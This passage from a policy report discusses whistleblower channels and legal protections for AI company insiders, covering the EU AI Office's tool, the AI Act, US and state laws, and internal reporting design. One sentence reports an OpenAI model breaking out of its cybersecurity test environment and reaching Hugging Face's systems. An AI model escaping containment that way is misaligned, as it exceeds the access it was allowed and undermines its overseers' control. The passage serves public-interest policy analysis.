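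The retailer's terms should therefore say that an employee may go to a public authority before, after or instead of reporting internally, and may keep both payments. A small scheme with these terms could work for ordinary dangers that nobody is trying to hide. For example, a store assistant might report hearing a customer repeat the chatbot's advice about bleach. The scheme would do little for the employee who knows about the forty complaints, because her manager has already read them.

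## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI company insiders

An employee whose manager already knows about a problem needs somewhere else to send evidence of it, and protection from being fired for reporting it. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers at AI companies in November 2025. EU law did not clearly protect the people who used it until more than eight months later.

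### The European AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Act whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, or certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram or Google Search.

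It is less clear whether people who work for deployers may use the tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page mentions only providers, but the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page and a list from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also include deployers. A home-goods retailer that licenses its chatbot's model and sells only on its own website would be outside the AI Office's remit either way, so its employees would report to a national authority. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names.

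People may report suspected breaches of the AI Act, for example if the developer of one of the most advanced models protects it poorly against hackers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes the AI Office as also welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". People can therefore report a danger without being sure it breaks the Act.

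Usually, nobody can ask the sender of an anonymous report follow-up questions. The tool solves this with a secure inbox on its website. The whistleblower sends a report and any documents, then returns later to read and answer questions without giving a name. For instance, if an engineer reported that her employer had cut short a safety test, the AI Office could ask which test it was and who has the original results.

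Pingen reports that the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, says three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they pass identifying information to anyone else. The Initiative helped with the reporting tool's policies and thinks highly of them, but says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

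The inbox hides the sender's name, but the contents of a report can still identify her. If only five people have seen a memo, whoever sent a copy is probably one of them. A whistleblower might instead describe the memo and let the AI Office request it from the company.

### Protection since August 2026

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 forbids employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing people for reporting breaches of certain EU laws. Until 2 August 2026, it did not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches. An employee could still be protected if the conduct she reported also broke rules on product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Otherwise, she had to rely on the AI Office to keep her identity secret.

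That protection now appears to be in force. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its rules, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

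According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI workers, an employer who dismisses someone after they make a report has to show that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. A whistleblower who wins gets her job back with full back pay. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach, so she is still protected if she made an honest mistake. She can also go to the press if the authorities have not responded properly within three months, or immediately if the danger is imminent.

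However, an insider has to rely on her own country's version of the Directive. By July 2025 every member state had passed a law to carry it out, but the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short on what people could report and how well they were protected. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws, and it is unclear how many have added it. Protection also depends on where the job is. An engineer in California may use the AI Office's tool, but she doesn't get EU protection from retaliation unless EU law governs her work.

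Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have been postponed to December 2027, and some to August 2028. A company that ignores a duty before it takes effect has not broken the Act, so an employee who reports this may need protection under another law.

There are no known official figures on how many people have used the tool. The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so a lack of public successes so far would not prove that the tool has failed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the tool among those the Commission will use for enforcement. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to an investigation, would help potential whistleblowers decide whether to take the risk.

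### American law and dangers that break no law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, and state laws that vary widely. People who report securities fraud to the SEC have separate protection and may receive an award. The table compares the main laws that could apply to AI and shows what each would do for the retailer's employee if she worked where it applied.

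| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | The employee with forty complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Protected if she reasonably suspects such a breach, for example of consumer law |
| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach, such as lying to investors |
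| California's SB 53 | Some safety employees at frontier developers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Not protected |
| Illinois's general law | All employees | Among other things, substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public | Probably protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and substantial and specific dangers | Probably protected |

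Laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking work well where detailed safety rules already exist. A railway worker who reports a faulty brake can probably point to the regulation it violates. AI has few such rules. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model needs only a little persuasion to give very effective help with making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, California's general whistleblower law would not protect the tester for warning the government.

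Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

Such an employee could be sued as well as fired, because the warning might contain trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester with evidence about biological weapons might not qualify.

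### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has its own version. The Act would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law involving AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades. A whistleblower could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

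An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that her report contributed to it. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement against her or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The Act had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment has since been added to the bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

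Supporters want to strengthen the Act before it passes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the part on dangers. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. The company could cite almost any response as a defence. For example, the retailer's manager could say he had forwarded the forty complaints to a working group. The wording gives a company some credit for dealing with a problem, but an employee often can't know what managers have done about her report.

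The table shows the other main changes that they propose.

| Weakness in the Act | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| It covers breaches of federal law only | Add state laws on AI, and reports to state authorities |
| It leaves out staff of independent organisations that test a developer's models | Cover anyone with access under a written agreement |
| It is unclear whether lost pay includes shares | Include shares in double back pay |
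| Employees may struggle to link a dismissal to a report | Presume retaliation for 90 days after a report, unless the employer proves otherwise |
| It does not deal with visas | Treat withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let her stay and work while her case continues |
| It voids confidentiality agreements but does not ban terms that frighten people into silence | Ban any term that discourages a protected report |
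| It has no fines for retaliation | Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation |
| It does not protect people who go public | Protect them if official channels fail or the danger is serious and imminent |

The amendment on shares makes a large difference. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. If lost pay includes only the cash half, doubling it gives an engineer about what she would have earned anyway, and nothing for the shares she loses from earlier years.

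The 90-day rule would help employees because the company usually has most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone. But an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report first to gain protection. The company could respond with warnings it wrote before the report, but it would have trouble if the manager had not kept records. California already has a similar 90-day presumption.

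### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports about dangers that break no law, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bath advice would fall far below that threshold, as would most of the harm that chatbots have done so far.

The law also covers few people. An earlier draft would have protected employees and contractors at frontier AI companies. The final version protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happened to see an alarming test result would not qualify, nor would a contractor who ran the test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Bloomberg Government's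 *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that workers will stay silent because the law gives them no adequate way to recover their losses, but calls it the strongest state protection.

California's general whistleblower law reduces the effect of this exclusion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. If a developer breaks the law by failing to do so, any employee who reports the failure to a manager or the government should be protected under the general law, whatever their job. The excluded employees lack protection mainly when the danger they report doesn't involve a legal violation.

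New York has gone further in asking insiders to come forward. On 17 September 2026, its attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's website, anonymously if they wish. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation. James cannot enforce the RAISE Act's safety rules until January 2027, but she can already act on poor data security, fraud and hacking. In November she set up a unit to enforce the law on AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

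The appeal gave people a place to report but no new legal rights. New York's existing law may help, since Sayidali and colleagues name the state as an exception to the usual rule that only people who report lawbreaking are protected. It is unclear how many people have responded.

### Published policies and the OpenAI dismissals

Most employees will probably report to their own company first, so its rules for handling reports matter more than any government website. Through its Publish Your Policies campaign, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asks AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. It found that five of six companies had not done so, and it is unclear how many have since.

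When an AI company publishes its internal reporting policy, job applicants can compare it with other companies' policies, and outside lawyers can spot a policy that sends every complaint to the executive responsible for the product. Publication also makes it harder for the company to change the rules after a difficult report. But a published policy doesn't show how the company treats people who use it.

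In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

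The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider would need to know exactly what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's arrangement with METR allowed, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for sharing similar information. It would also help to know whether the three had recently raised concerns that managers disliked. OpenAI has most of this evidence, and the researchers may be unable to publish what they have without breaking the same confidentiality rules. The two explanations can also both be true, since a company may punish a real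 breach more harshly because the employee is a critic.

Existing whistleblower laws might not settle the case even if all the facts were public. California's general law protects reports made within the company or to a government agency, and METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a government agency. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't list outside evaluators as permitted recipients of a report. The proposed amendment on evaluators would protect METR's staff if they reported a developer, but it would not necessarily protect a developer's employee for talking to METR. The 90-day presumption would matter only if the researchers had also made a protected report to a manager or a public authority shortly before OpenAI dismissed them, and it is unclear whether they had.

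A company can prevent some of these disputes by writing down what its staff may tell each outside evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. It should also have someone outside the chain of command review any plan to dismiss an employee who has recently raised a safety concern.

### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Employers have good reasons to limit what insiders may disclose. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also show criminals or foreign governments how to reproduce it.

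The law usually protects confidential reports to people who can act on them more strongly than it protects public reports. The US federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets follows this approach, and a new law could extend it to reports of serious dangers even when no rule has been broken. In the EU, a whistleblower may disclose a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. She might therefore send a regulator the results of a failed safety test but leave out the model's source code.

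Employers also worry about mistaken reports, which can take weeks to investigate and damage the reputations of the people accused. An employee often sees only part of the evidence. She may find a failed test without knowing that another team has already fixed the fault. But if the law protected only people who turned out to be right, she would have to investigate the company herself before reporting anything. Requiring a reasonable belief is a better compromise, because it protects an honest mistake but not a claim she knows is false. The EU Directive also requires companies to keep the accused person's identity confidential.

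Insiders can get help before they make a report. Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Psst, another organisation, lets people store encrypted information and choose to be contacted only if others raise similar concerns. This suits an employee who suspects her evidence is part of a larger problem.

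### An internal channel for a deployer

EU rules require organisations with at least 50 employees to have an internal reporting channel, so a European retailer with 500 would already need one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered safety employees report anonymously inside the company. The developers must also give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with senior officers and directors every quarter. The American retailer doesn't have to do any of this, but it can copy the useful parts.

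Reports should go to someone who doesn't manage the chatbot or earn a bonus from its sales. This could be the head of internal audit, or an outside law firm or ombudsman for employees who don't trust anyone at the company. The recipient needs permission to read the complaint records and chat logs without asking the chatbot's manager. Otherwise the manager who shelved the forty complaints would learn of the report immediately and could decide what the recipient sees.

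The retailer can pay an outside supplier to run an inbox like the AI Office's. Employees should be able to open it from their own phones, since an employer can monitor work devices. Even then, the investigator should avoid repeating details that only one person could know. If only two people saw the forty complaints, he could request all safety complaints from the past year instead of asking for those forty.

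The EU gives recipients a week to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. These deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but much too long for a live danger. If the chatbot told two customers a day to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, about 180 customers would get that advice in three months. The recipient should therefore assess any report of physical danger the same day and be able to block the topic at once. The person who sent the report should hear what happened within a week and get monthly updates until the case closes.

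The recipient also needs direct access to the company's board of directors. The audit committee could receive a summary of all reports every three months, and immediate notice of any report that accuses a senior executive or that managers have refused to act on. An accused executive should not see the report or choose the investigator. The board should also check what has happened to people a year after they report, including their pay, promotions and any departures.

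None of this works if employees believe their contracts forbid them to contact a public authority. When the retailer checks its agreements against the SEC's rule, it should therefore look for limits on reports to any authority, and include contractor agreements and the licence with the model's developer. A broad confidentiality clause in that licence could make an employee afraid to show a regulator the conversation in which the chatbot told a customer to mix the two cleaners.
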